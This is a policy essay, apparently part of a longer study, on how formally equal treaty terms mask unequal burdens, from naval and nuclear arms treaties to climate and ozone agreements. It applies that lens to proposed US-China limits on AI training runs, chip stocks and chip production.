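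The Paris Agreement expects more of developed countries but does not list them. On the last day of the conference, the American delegation found a sentence saying that developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide cuts. It insisted on "should", because a binding duty might have required Senate approval, and the change let President Obama join without it.

This equality made the limits much less binding. Under Kyoto's rules, a country that missed its target would have had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30 percent penalty. Under Paris, a party must submit a plan and take measures toward it, but missing its target does not break the agreement, and the compliance committee may not punish anyone.

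Kyoto's penalty was weaker in practice than its rules suggested, because a country could escape it by refusing a target for the next period. Kyoto was therefore a binding system that large emitters could leave or avoid, while the Paris Agreement was looser but nearly all of them joined it. Even so, the United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

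Self-chosen pledges also resemble an offer Britain considered making to Japan in 1934, under which each navy would have declared its building programme without promising the others to keep to it. Such pledges keep the unequal numbers out of the treaty, but then no party can hold another to its number.

### Choosing the yardstick

Who benefits from a universal rule depends largely on what the rule measures. In an invented example, a rich country of 200 million people uses 240,000 tonnes of a chemical each year, and a poor country of one billion uses 60,000. Their negotiators could write any of these rules without naming either country.

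| Rule | Rich country may use | Poor country may use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each halves its present use | 120,000 | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| One ceiling for each country | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| One amount per person (0.15 kg minus a sixth, or 0.125 kg) | 25,000 | 125,000 | 150,000 |
| Users above 0.3 kg a head must halve; others may rise to 0.3 kg | 120,000 | 300,000 | 420,000 |

The first three rules allow the same total use, but the poor country's share ranges from a fifth to five-sixths. The last rule resembles Article 5 during its ten-year delay. The time limit on that delay mattered because the rule could more than cancel the rich country's cut.

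A percentage cut from a baseline favours whoever used most in the baseline year, because the heavy user is still allowed to use more than others. It also favours a country whose use has fallen since then. Russia's Kyoto target was to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, but its economy had collapsed and its emissions had already dropped by about a third. It could meet the target without doing anything, and had spare allowances to sell.

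A per-person allowance favours populous countries that use little, especially China and India, but does not help a small poor country that needs one large factory. Rich countries have accepted such allowances much more readily as a temporary limit on growth, as in the Montreal Protocol, than as a way to divide a fixed total.

A threshold favours every country below it, but it treats countries just below and just above it very differently. A developing country that consumed 0.29 kg a head could delay its cuts by ten years, while one that consumed 0.31 kg could not delay them. A threshold is therefore easiest to agree on when few countries are close to it.

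The NPT's cutoff date favoured countries that had tested before it. The test ban had no such date, but it gave a similar advantage to countries that had run atmospheric tests before it took effect, because they could keep the data. China and France stayed outside the treaty, so the founders' advantage lasted only until those two had run the tests they needed.

The timing of a baseline also matters. A past year is hard to manipulate because countries can no longer change what they did in it. But in 1987 the Montreal Protocol set developing countries' baseline at their use in 1995–97, which gave them eight years' notice that using more in those years would raise the level from which they had to cut.

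## Why some of these designs lasted and others did not

The Montreal Protocol's formulas have lasted since 1987, while Kyoto's list of named countries lasted only slightly beyond its first round of targets. The table compares these treaties with the others. Its audience column involves some judgment, since governments rarely record whom they are trying to please. The table omits the Paris Agreement because each government sets its own target under that agreement.

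| Treaty | Design | Where the inequality sat | Main audience for the form | How long the limits held | What ended them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1922 and 1930 | Unequal limits with an offset | In the tonnages, in plain view | Politicians and officers in Tokyo | 1922 to 1936 | Japan gave notice after failing to win parity |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Unequal limits, with American strengths uncounted | In the launcher limits | None; Congress objected | Five years from 1972 | Its term ran out |
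| SALT II | Equal totals with sublimits | Larger Soviet cuts; heavy missiles for one side only | US Senate | 1979 to 1986, by parallel promises | The US abandoned them, alleging violations |
| INF Treaty | Zero for both | Larger Soviet cuts | Soviet officials and public | 1987 to 2019 | The US withdrew, accusing Russia of building a banned missile |
| CFE Treaty | Equal ceilings for two alliances | Larger Eastern cuts; limits inside Russia | Governments in both alliances | 1990 to 2007 | Russia suspended its participation |
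| New START | Equal ceilings with freedom to mix | Larger American cuts; undercounted bombers | US Senate | 2011 to 2026 | It expired |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Disarmament pledge | Two classes of states | Non-nuclear governments | Since 1970 | Still in force |
| Iran nuclear deal | End dates, with sanctions relief as an offset | Nuclear limits on Iran alone | Iranian officials and public | 2016 to 2018 with all parties taking part | The US withdrew, and Iran then exceeded the limits |
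| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Universal rule | The founders' earlier tests | Non-nuclear governments | Since 1963 | Still in force |
| Montreal Protocol | Universal rule with a formula | Earlier cuts for industrial countries | Governments of rich and poor countries | Since 1987 | Still in force |
| Kyoto Protocol | Named groups | Targets for industrial countries only | Developing countries | 2008 to 2012 | Several large emitters refused new targets |

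Equal wording doesn't predict how long a treaty lasts. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is openly unequal and has lasted longer than every equal ceiling in the table. Japan kept to openly lower naval limits for almost as long as New START was in force.

The number of parties seems to matter more. The three treaties still in force are open to nearly all states, so they can stay in force without some of those states, as the test ban did without France and China. Either party to a two-country treaty can end it by leaving.

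### Four possible explanations

Perhaps a design lasts as long as both sides have a use for it. Ford needed an equal total at home, so Brezhnev agreed to one at Vladivostok in 1974, even though the Americans did not plan to fill it. In the Iran deal, the two sides could interpret the clause on equal treatment differently. But the Senate never voted on SALT II, and the United States left the Iran deal within three years. Wording that suits both governments helps them sign, but the next government may have no use for it.

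Another possible explanation is that a design lasts as long as the real balance behind it stays the same. The CFE treaty fits this explanation, because its ceilings stayed in place after one of the two alliances they balanced had dissolved, and so does Kyoto, because China's emissions soon overtook America's. The naval treaties do not fit, because Japan left while the fleets were still at the ratio agreed in 1930.

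The Montreal Protocol also did not need a stable balance, because its formula allowed for growth in China and India. A changing balance probably does the most damage to treaties that name countries or groups, because the parties have to renegotiate to keep up.

The disadvantaged side may also need something it can show at home. This need is a good explanation of which countries joined. Japan kept the battleship *Mutsu* and won a freeze on American bases, and China and India joined the ozone treaty once it included funding. China and France gained nothing they valued from the 1963 test ban and never signed it. The need for a visible gain explains less about how long treaties lasted. Russia suspended New START even though the United States had made the larger cuts, and Japan abandoned the base freeze. Iran's reward, sanctions relief, was unusually easy to take back, and Iran exceeded its limits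 after Trump withdrew it.

The last explanation is that a promise of later equality has to remain believable. This fits Japan, which accepted the 1930 limits with a right to reopen the question in 1935 and left when the other powers would not agree to equal limits. It fits the Non-Proliferation Treaty badly, because the five nuclear states still have their weapons, yet North Korea is the only party that has announced its withdrawal. Japan wanted more ships and could build them, whereas most non-nuclear states have shown little wish for a bomb. In the Iran deal, the promise caused trouble because American critics believed the caps would end and objected to the end dates.

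None of the four explanations accounts for every case, and eleven cases are too few to tell overlapping explanations apart. The closest to a common pattern is that a design lasted as long as every party able to wreck it preferred it to the alternative. This is nearly a truism, but it is a reason to watch the parties that could do well without the treaty.

### Equality in peace agreements

The most relevant statistical research concerns civil wars. Druckman and Albin, in *Distributive justice and the durability of peace agreements*, studied 16 agreements, nearly all from the late 1980s and the 1990s. Two coders scored each text on four principles: equality, proportionality (shares that match some relevant difference, such as a group's size), compensation for past harm, and need. They gave a principle 0 if it was absent and 2 if the agreement would have been fundamentally different without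 it.

They compared these scores with a three-level rating of how well the parties carried out the agreement. Equality had a correlation of 0.76 with success, where 1 would be a perfect match. No other principle had a correlation above 0.16. All four agreements with the top score for equality (Guatemala, Mozambique, Namibia and Zimbabwe) also had the top rating for success.

Some of those conflicts were easier to settle. Druckman and Albin measured difficulty on an eight-point index that covered factors such as hostile neighbours and groups likely to wreck the peace. Guatemala and Namibia scored zero. Controlling for difficulty reduced the correlation for equality to 0.63, and Druckman and Albin still call difficulty the primary influence on whether an agreement succeeds.

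Druckman and Albin left Rwanda out of their main analysis, and the reason they gave deserves some suspicion. The 1993 Arusha Accords scored high on justice and failed terribly. Druckman and Albin dropped the case because an embattled president had signed under pressure, which made the terms "false justice". Excluding a failure on those grounds comes close to assuming that real justice works. The correlation for equality is 0.76 with or without Rwanda. But for all four principles combined, their published scores give a correlation of 0.56 without Rwanda and about 0.45 with it, which is no longer statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

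Albin and Druckman (2012) found in a follow-up study, *Equality Matters*, that agreements based on equality lasted longer whatever the difference in power between the parties. Two types of equality, equal treatment and equal shares, stood out. An arms treaty with an equal ceiling offers equal treatment but may leave the shares very unequal, so the finding only partly supports such a treaty.

There are other reasons for caution. After a civil war, former enemies have to live under one government, unlike the United States and Russia. And outside civil wars, equality may not be the principle that matters. Druckman and Albin also rated the Oslo Protocol, a 1994 European treaty on sulphur emissions, as highly durable. Proportionality and compensation shaped its main terms, while equality appeared mostly in the allocation of seats on a conciliation commission.

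*Bargaining over Weapons* examines ten bilateral and ten multilateral arms control negotiations. In the bilateral negotiations, fair procedure was associated with more effective outcomes, although half of the cases accounted for most of this effect. In the multilateral negotiations, fair distribution was associated with more substantial agreements. The article measures effectiveness, so it does not show whether fairer treaties last longer.

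### What voters make of unequal terms

Trade offers the most direct evidence on how voters react to unequal terms. *Fair Share?* (Brutger and Rathbun 2021) surveyed a national sample of Americans about possible trade deals. Respondents found deals fairest, and liked them best, when countries made equal concessions and received equal benefits. But they reacted much more strongly when the United States came out behind than when it came out ahead, a pattern the paper calls "asymmetric fairness".

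If voters judge missile limits in the same way, an American president could easily defend a treaty that favoured the United States but would need equal wording to defend one that did not. Senator Jackson's 1972 amendment fits this pattern, since it was aimed only at limits that left the United States inferior.

Some voters judge differently. *Fairness According to Whom?* reports a national survey experiment in which Black Americans cared less about falling behind than white Americans did, and were more willing to support trade policies that benefited both countries. *What's Fair in International Politics?*, also based on a national American sample, distinguishes people who want equal outcomes from people who want each country to contribute its fair share. The second group was much more sensitive to how countries share burdens. These voters might accept unequal limits if they thought each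 country had contributed fairly, and object to equal limits if the other side had given up nothing.

Americans can also dislike their own country's advantage. In a survey experiment that Brutger describes in *At What Cost?*, liberals disliked American dominance of international organisations because it made the organisations seem less fair.

Arms control is popular, at least in general terms. In a survey of 5,002 people in the United States and Europe, more than 85 percent in every country wanted a new arms control treaty with Russia, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *New Report* (2024). The respondents also said they knew rather little about the subject. According to the center's *New article on public support for arms control*, Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf argue that people therefore rely on simple frames and on cues from politicians and experts.

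The choice of which number to cite could be important. A senator could accurately describe New START either as setting the same limit for each side or as requiring only the United States to cut its deployed missiles and bombers. An experiment that gave each description to half of its respondents would test the value of equal wording far more directly than a survey about trade.

Public support may not save a treaty. NTI's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of 1,000 registered voters, commissioned by two groups that favour nuclear limits. In the poll, 91 percent wanted a new agreement with Russia to keep the existing limits or lower them. New START expired about two weeks later.

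### Hypocrisy and hierarchy

Two theories of sovereignty offer different reasons why unequal arrangements survive among states that call themselves equal.

Stephen Krasner, an American political scientist, uses the term "organised hypocrisy" for cases where norms are decoupled from actions: "Actors say one thing and do another" (*Rethinking the sovereign state model*, 2001). He expects it wherever leaders must appeal to different constituencies. It is especially common between states because foreign and domestic audiences hold different norms, and because no higher authority can stop a powerful government from ignoring a principle.

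In 1974, Kissinger advised Ford to press for equal totals for political rather than military reasons. This advice fits Krasner's account well, although Krasner writes mainly about intervention in other states' affairs.

Krasner also separates contracts, which leave at least one party better off and none worse off, from coercion, in which a stronger state makes a weaker one worse off. The Iran deal shows how much this distinction depends on the starting point. The deal looks like a contract when compared with the sanctions years, because it left Iran better off, but it looks more like the result of coercion when compared with the years before the sanctions.

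If Krasner is right, a gap between equal words and unequal practice is normal and can last for centuries, and exposing it doesn't necessarily end it. But his theory predicts this gap almost everywhere, so it doesn't explain why Russia suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007 while non-nuclear states stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Gerry Simpson, an international lawyer, is more interested in inequality that the law openly admits. *Great powers and outlaw states* (Simpson, 2004) describes how a legal order based on sovereign equality has accommodated the great powers since the early nineteenth century and regulated the states it treats as outlaws.

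*Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux* (2012) calls the great powers' position legalised hegemony and repeats an earlier definition of the term. Under that definition, a small group of powerful states has privileges, rights and duties because the minor powers recognise its superior status as a political fact. Within the group, relations follow "a rough principle of sovereign equality". The Security Council veto is an obvious example of legalised hegemony, and the status of the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty is another.

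The rule of rough equality inside the group helps explain why, in the 1970s, Washington and Moscow supported a treaty that openly ranked other states below them but insisted on equal totals or "equal security" between themselves. It may also explain why Japan minded its ratio so much. Japan had joined the leading naval powers, yet the treaties still gave it a lower ratio than the United States and Britain.

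Simpson's definition suggests that such an arrangement could fail if the minor powers stopped recognising it. The states that adopted a ban on all nuclear weapons in 2017 refused that recognition to the five nuclear-weapon states, at least in words. But almost all of them remain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so their refusal has so far had very little effect on the five.

### Does the wording matter at all?

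A sceptic could argue that power and interest settle these bargains and that diplomats add the equal wording afterwards. The INF Treaty supports this view, because Gorbachev had his own reasons to cut missiles. *The Importance of Power Balance in Nuclear Arms Negotiations* uses the same treaty and the Cuban Missile Crisis to defend a theory that differences in power explain bargaining results.

The best evidence that the form of equality matters is that governments have sometimes made concessions to get it. Ford did so at Vladivostok when he dropped Kissinger's proposed delays, although that concession was probably small. Wording can also matter when the balance of power would allow several different agreements. Druckman and Albin describe equality as a focal point, an obvious solution on which negotiators can converge when each would accept a range of others. This evidence suggests that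 form can affect whether governments reach a deal and some of its details, but rarely the balance of power within it.

A more basic weakness of the table is that it includes only treaties that governments signed. In an invented example, 20 negotiations use equal terms and 20 use unequal ones. Equal terms are easy to accept, so 16 of the first 20 negotiations produce a treaty, and eight of those treaties last. Only the keenest governments accept unequal terms, so four of the other 20 produce a treaty, but three of those last. Unequal treaties then look more durable, because 75 percent of those signed last, compared with 50 percent of the equal ones, even though equal terms produced eight lasting treaties and unequal terms produced three.

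The bias could also run the other way, if governments offer equal terms mainly to rivals they already trust. Studying more peace agreements would not solve the problem. *Justice Matters* (Druckman and Wagner, 2019) analysed fifty, but these too were all agreements that negotiators had concluded.

Failed talks provide a partial check on whether equal wording is enough to secure agreement. It was not enough in the naval talks of 1934 or the long talks on troops in Central Europe, where negotiators had rival formulas for equality. But two failures are too few to establish how often unequal proposals fail, and governments may never make the most unequal ones because they expect a refusal.

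Inspections and data exchanges raise a different doubt, since they publish the numbers that equal wording is supposed to soften. Anyone could see from the New START figures in 2011 how far the United States was ahead in deployed missiles and bombers. Equal wording would fail here if it depended on secrecy, but it more likely depends on few people looking at the figures, which surveys of public knowledge support. A politician who opposes the treaty can still turn the figures into a simple message, so publishing them makes equal wording less reliable but not useless.

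People who discover an inequality later may resent it more than one they knew about from the start. Druckman and Albin suggest that agreements don't last as long when one side uses the language of justice only as a tactic, but their data do not test this. They also cite the philosopher Jon Elster's reading of Tocqueville, that the same difference becomes harder to bear as conditions become more equal. A treaty that promised equality could therefore make the remaining gaps more painful.

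In none of the cases in the table did a government discover a hidden inequality years later. Moscow had understood the arithmetic of the ceilings in 1990, and Russia objected to them in 2007 because the alliances behind them had changed. Stating a ratio openly did not prevent resentment either, as Japan's campaign against the 60 percent ratio showed. Voters are more likely to be surprised than governments. If Americans react most strongly to terms that leave them behind, as Brutger and Rathbun found for trade, the risk is greatest for a president who presents a treaty as equal and leaves an opponent to point out the unequal cuts.

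## How evenly the proposed AI compute limits would bind

A president who defended an equal limit on compute (the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems) could face this attack, because American companies own several times as much compute as Chinese companies. How unequal the cuts would be depends on what the treaty limits.

### Four things a treaty could limit

Negotiators could cap the size of a single training run, the computation that creates or changes an AI model. Its size is usually measured in total FLOP, or arithmetic operations. They could also regulate clusters of linked chips above a certain size, cap each country's stock of chips, or cap the number of new chips produced. Proposals often count chips in H100-equivalents, which express different chips as multiples of Nvidia's H100.

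| What the treaty limits | What identical numbers make equal | What can stay unequal |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | The largest new model either country may train | The number of runs, and the chips available to run finished models |
| One cluster | The size at which the rules begin to apply | The number of clusters |
| National stock | The most chips either country may hold | What each actually holds below the ceiling |
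| Chip production | The number of new chips a year | The chips that already exist, and who can make more |

A cap on training runs resembles the naval treaty of 1936, which limited the size of each battleship but not the number. A cap on each country's stock of chips resembles New START's limit of 700 missiles and bombers. A low cap on stocks could force the United States to give up most of its chips, while a cap on training runs would let it keep them all but restrict how it used them.

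### How much compute each country has

*Why America Wins*, written before 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI scenarios, puts China's share of the world's advanced compute at 15 percent and the United States' share at five times that, or about 75 percent.

A newer count attributes less to China. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Epoch counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million (5.5 percent of the world total) to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

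If all the traced chips were American, the United States would lead China by 14 to 1. If China also owned every chip in the mixed group, the lead would shrink to 3.5 to 1. Neither extreme is likely, but the older ratio of 5 to 1 falls between them, so the two estimates don't show that China's share has fallen. The two alliances in the Cold War talks on troops in Central Europe never settled a much smaller disagreement about their starting numbers.

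Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is or who uses it. Epoch had matched only 15 percent of the chips to specific buildings. A Chinese company can rent American-owned chips in a third country, and a count by owner would assign those chips to the United States.

National totals also don't show how each country's chips are divided among companies. According to the AI Futures Project, Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, barely 1 percent. In the group's scenario, China gathers 10 percent of the world's compute into one national project. That would match or exceed OpenAI's share, though the United States would still have five times as much compute as China overall.

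The gap may also be growing. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest $53 billion over three years. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy give a similar American figure, about $670 billion in one year, or 2 percent of the country's economic output. Chan's comparison overstates the national gap because it includes four American companies and only one Chinese company. But if a treaty froze stocks at their level on signing, each year of delay would probably favour the United States.

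### A cap that freezes the lead

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation. MIRI believes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, would probably kill everyone if companies built it with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The draft applies these thresholds to every country in the same words.

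The upper threshold is low enough to stop developers in both China and the United States from training new models with as much compute as they have already used. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the largest permitted new run would use about a quarter of R1's compute and a fifth of gpt-oss-120B's.

The training cap of 10^24 FLOP is also low enough that the American lead in chips would hardly matter for training. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the cap. At the same rate, about 11,700 H100s would need one day. China's 1.12 million chips are nearly a hundred times that number, and even if each did only a quarter of an H100's work, China could complete the largest permitted run in about an hour. The United States could use its extra chips to carry out more runs, but not to train a larger model.

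The United States could still use its chips to run existing models for more people and more tasks, which the draft allows. The ratio of chip holdings would therefore stay the same, and the country would keep whatever economic advantage comes from running more AI.

The draft is perhaps most unequal in its treatment of existing models. Countries could keep using models trained before the agreement, including the 50 to 100 trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Further training of these models would be limited to 10^23 FLOP. Under another article, governments would get no access to models they did not train unless the owner agreed. If American companies had the best models when the treaty took effect, they could keep them, but no Chinese company could legally train a new one on the same scale.

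The date of entry into force would work like the NPT's cutoff date, or like the 1963 test ban, which let its founders keep the results of their earlier tests. The date would matter less for models published for anyone to download, because both countries could use those. DeepSeek's large models would be protected too.

The draft's introduction, however, lists giving up the American technological lead as one of the agreement's drawbacks. The United States would give up any further lead it might have built by continuing to train larger models, but the agreement would also stop China from closing the existing gap, which the MIRI researchers put at around six months. An American negotiator would see the treaty as a sacrifice only if they believed the gap was about to grow, while a Chinese negotiator who expected to catch up would see it as a loss.

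### Two vetoes and one set of inspectors

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could act only when its members agreed, and either could veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. In an emergency, the director of that body could change a threshold for 30 days, but keeping the change would require the Council's approval. If the two governments disagreed, the old threshold would return, which would favour whichever government preferred it.

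Countries other than the United States and China would have much less power. A training run above 10^22 FLOP anywhere would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A French company would need the consent of two foreign governments, while France would have no similar power over American or Chinese companies. This treats the two strongest states as equals and openly ranks the others below them, much like the legalised hegemony that Gerry Simpson describes. The Council could admit more members, but the draft does not name any.

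Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. This rule would require monitoring but wouldn't limit how many such clusters a country could have. The United States would have to admit more inspectors because it has more chips. Large data centres could stay where they were if their owners installed the right equipment, but smaller clusters might have to move.

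The counting rule for clusters could be stricter on slower chips. A cluster is covered if it exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Seventeen chips with the same memory as an H100 but half the speed would exceed the memory limit and fall under inspection, although their combined speed would equal that of only eight and a half H100s. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market with plenty of memory but much less speed, to comply with American export rules. If China relied on chips like this, it would have to declare clusters less powerful than American ones that escaped inspection.

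The draft would allow less intrusive inspection methods at sensitive sites, such as military data centres. According to the notes on that article, different inspection rules might make the agreement seem unfair. If both governments declared many sites sensitive, the rule would favour the one with more to hide.

### Buying chips but not the means to make them

The draft would by default approve sales of AI chips between member countries, subject to tracking. American export controls now restrict what China can buy, so if the United States joined the agreement in good faith, Chinese companies could buy far more powerful chips than they can today. This access could compensate China for accepting limits on training.

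Chipmaking equipment would be harder to buy because selling it, even to another member, would require consensus in the Council. The United States could therefore block sales to China. China could also block American purchases, but that power would be much less useful. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. Both companies are outside China, and the United States can already buy from them.

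The draft also restricts research into better chip fabrication and faster or more efficient AI chips. China is trying to catch up in these fields, so a ban on progress would hurt it more than it would hurt the United States. The text leaves open whether a Chinese engineer reproducing a technique already used in Taiwan would count as making an advance. The technical body would decide, but either Council member could veto its decision.

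Article VI of the draft lets the Council limit annual chip production, but no article caps a country's total stock of chips. The production limit is meant to prevent any country from building up enough spare capacity to leave the agreement and quickly develop superintelligence, while still allowing the replacement of ageing chips and a modest increase for approved uses. The draft does not explain how the countries would divide the new chips. If each country could only replace the chips it already had, an American lead of 14 to 1 would last as long as the agreement did.

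MIRI's proposed agreement has no end date, so it could last a very long time. A country could leave on 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice and no surrender of equipment. By leaving MIRI's agreement, the United States would lose more chips than China, while China would lose the domestic chip industry it has been building to avoid depending on foreign suppliers.

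Production caps are unusual even among such proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans and found production caps in only two, the MIRI draft and one by Al Ramiah and colleagues. Their tables also have no category for a cap on national chip stocks. A plan could still contain such a cap, since the tables cover only enforcement methods, but dividing chips between countries does not seem to have been a priority.

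### A borrowed promise and a one-sided inspection

Andrea Miotti's draft treaty also centres on a worldwide limit on the size of training runs. Its pledge on the AI arms race borrows the wording of the NPT's disarmament pledge in Article VI, which helps compensate non-nuclear states for their lower legal status. China would not have that lower status under a cap that applied to everyone, so there would be less to compensate for. The pledge would also not change how many chips each country holds.

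*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scenario with a more openly unequal exchange, in which China mainly inspects the United States and receives a share of the benefits of American AI. If most of the relevant chips are in the United States, most of the inspections will be there too, even if both countries have the same inspection rights. The benefits would compensate China for having less compute, much as the freeze on Pacific bases compensated Japan for having fewer battleships.

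Much would then depend on how large a share of the benefits China received and whether the United States could later withhold it. The report focuses on verification and does not discuss the terms of sharing. It also notes that the United States might not need an agreement if export controls and strong security preserved its lead, because it could then regulate the most advanced AI through domestic law. A Chinese negotiator might conclude that the offer would get worse as the American lead grew.

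### Plan A and its critics

The AI Futures Project published a longer proposal, Plan A, in July 2026. Its *AI 2040* calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* says the plan's central claim is that a treaty on compute is needed instead of voluntary promises by companies.

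Plan A acknowledges that the two countries start from unequal positions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, quotes a passage in which the United States of 2029 has "a significant advantage in compute which will compound the lead". But the numerical caps the essay describes are worldwide totals for different uses of AI, not limits for each country. The world could devote 100,000 H100-equivalents to services that guarantee not to store users' requests, 100 million to services with a weaker guarantee, and 100 billion to services with no such guarantee. The last figure is about 5,000 times Epoch's chip count, so it would not force either country to give up chips for a long time.

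China would get a chance to catch up rather than a fixed share. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman lists the concessions as access to algorithms, time for Chinese companies to improve, and eventually a place near the technological frontier. He argues that they would make the deal attractive in Beijing and unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would have the opposite problem, because China would see it as containment.

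The objection applies more strongly to Plan A than to the MIRI draft, which would stop both Chinese and American companies from training larger models. Friedman's second case fits the MIRI draft better.

Plan A also leaves much of the later bargaining open. Countries would ban a training method everywhere if most of them, "weighted by bargaining clout", thought it unsafe. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments sign agreements to restrict the use of raw power, and that neither country would accept such exposure without knowing how they would settle disputes. A reply from the scenario's side says that the group debated how much structure to include and that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present situation. Even if it would, a weaker country would have little reason to expect equal treatment from a rule that gives stronger countries more weight.

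The plan's enforcement method is also equal in form. Some Chinese data centres would be in Canada and some American ones in Mongolia, so that each country could destroy the other's if the other broke the agreement. The harm from losing them would depend on how much each economy relied on AI. The critical essay suggests that China might rely on it less and could then gain by starting mutual destruction. Chinese leaders would worry that an unstable American president might start it for reasons unrelated to AI.

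Friedman reports that Plan A's authors individually put the chance of it happening at 3 to 15 percent, and that their analysis gives it roughly a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

Other American critics reject limits on compute altogether. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, so the arms control method of counting and capping weapons does not suit it. It also argues that China knows it is behind and would gain by slowing everyone else down while it sped up. This would be a serious problem if China could evade the limits, but China would have to slow down as well if inspectors could enforce them.

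In the Plan A exchange, the critic also doubts that China would think it needed a deal, because its AI models trail American ones by only about eight months and it leads in electricity, batteries and industrial robots. The scenario's defender concedes that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up or did not see the danger of a small gap. But he adds that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal, so the United States might then want the deal more. The critic accepts this point. If Chinese leaders expect their other strengths to matter more than chips, they may refuse even an equal cap on compute.

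### What the two governments have agreed

The US government was considering tighter restrictions on Chinese chipmaking when it met with the Chinese government in May 2026. Fudan University reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the MATCH Act, which would align allies' export controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. During the meeting, the American AI company Anthropic published a report warning that Chinese developers could narrow the American lead to a few months by exploiting loopholes in export controls, renting compute abroad and training on the outputs of American models.

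In September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) uses the American name, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The American name suggests future systems that both countries might fear, while the Chinese one leaves more room to discuss access to today's technology. This may read too much into the names, since Beijing also said it valued Washington's use of the term.

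An incident channel can easily place equal obligations on both governments, because each can promise to report accidents without giving up any chips. The November meetings produced no reported limits on training runs, clusters, national chip stocks or chip production.

American export controls already limit China's compute without its consent. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces these controls partly to compute governance, the idea that governments can control AI by controlling the chips it needs. The treaty proposals rest on the same idea, so Chinese officials may suspect that an equal cap is another way to keep China behind.

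## Applying the designs to a compute split between the United States and China

No agreement yet limits either country's compute, so this section tests the designs on a hypothetical treaty. In this example, the United States holds 75 units of AI compute and China holds 15, the shares the AI Futures Project gave. The real gap may be wider, since according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

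### Equal rules from an unequal start

The table applies several equal rules to the two stocks for one year. For comparison, the last row assumes that there is no treaty and both stocks triple, as Epoch AI estimates the global stock did in 2025.

| Rule for both countries | United States after a year | China after a year | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 75, China doubling yearly | 75 | 30 | 2.5:1 | 45 |
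| Ceiling of 75, China doubling every six months | 75 | 60 | 1.25:1 | 15 |
| Growth of 20 percent | 90 | 18 | 5:1 | 72 |
| Additions of 10 units | 85 | 25 | 3.4:1 | 60 |
| No treaty, both tripling | 225 | 45 | 5:1 | 180 |

The ceiling of 75 freezes the United States' compute stock and lets China's grow fivefold. China would catch up in about 28 months if its stock doubled every year, or in 14 if it doubled every six months. Starting from Epoch's shares of 72 for the United States and 10 for China, catching up would take about 34 months with yearly doubling.

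China can use its allowance only if it can get the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, compared with 23 million from Nvidia. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

An equal ceiling could therefore preserve most of the American lead for years if export controls stayed in place. If the United States lifted them, China might catch up quickly, because American companies at their ceiling would stop expanding and Nvidia would want other customers. A Chinese negotiator would have good reason to refuse the ceiling unless the treaty also dealt with export controls.

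If both countries increase their compute by 20 percent a year, the ratio stays at 5 to 1, but the gap widens from 60 units to 72 in the first year. After five years the United States would have about 187 units and China about 37. After one year, each country has 60 percent less compute than in the no-treaty row, so an American official could call the sacrifice equal. A Chinese official could reply that the rule makes a temporary American lead permanent.

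If each country adds 10 units a year, the gap stays at 60 while the ratio falls, to 125 against 65 after five years. This rule is also easier to verify, because inspectors would count only new chips. Under a growth rule, the two governments would have to agree on what each held at the start, and Epoch AI warns that its estimates are significantly uncertain because companies mostly don't disclose exact chip sales.

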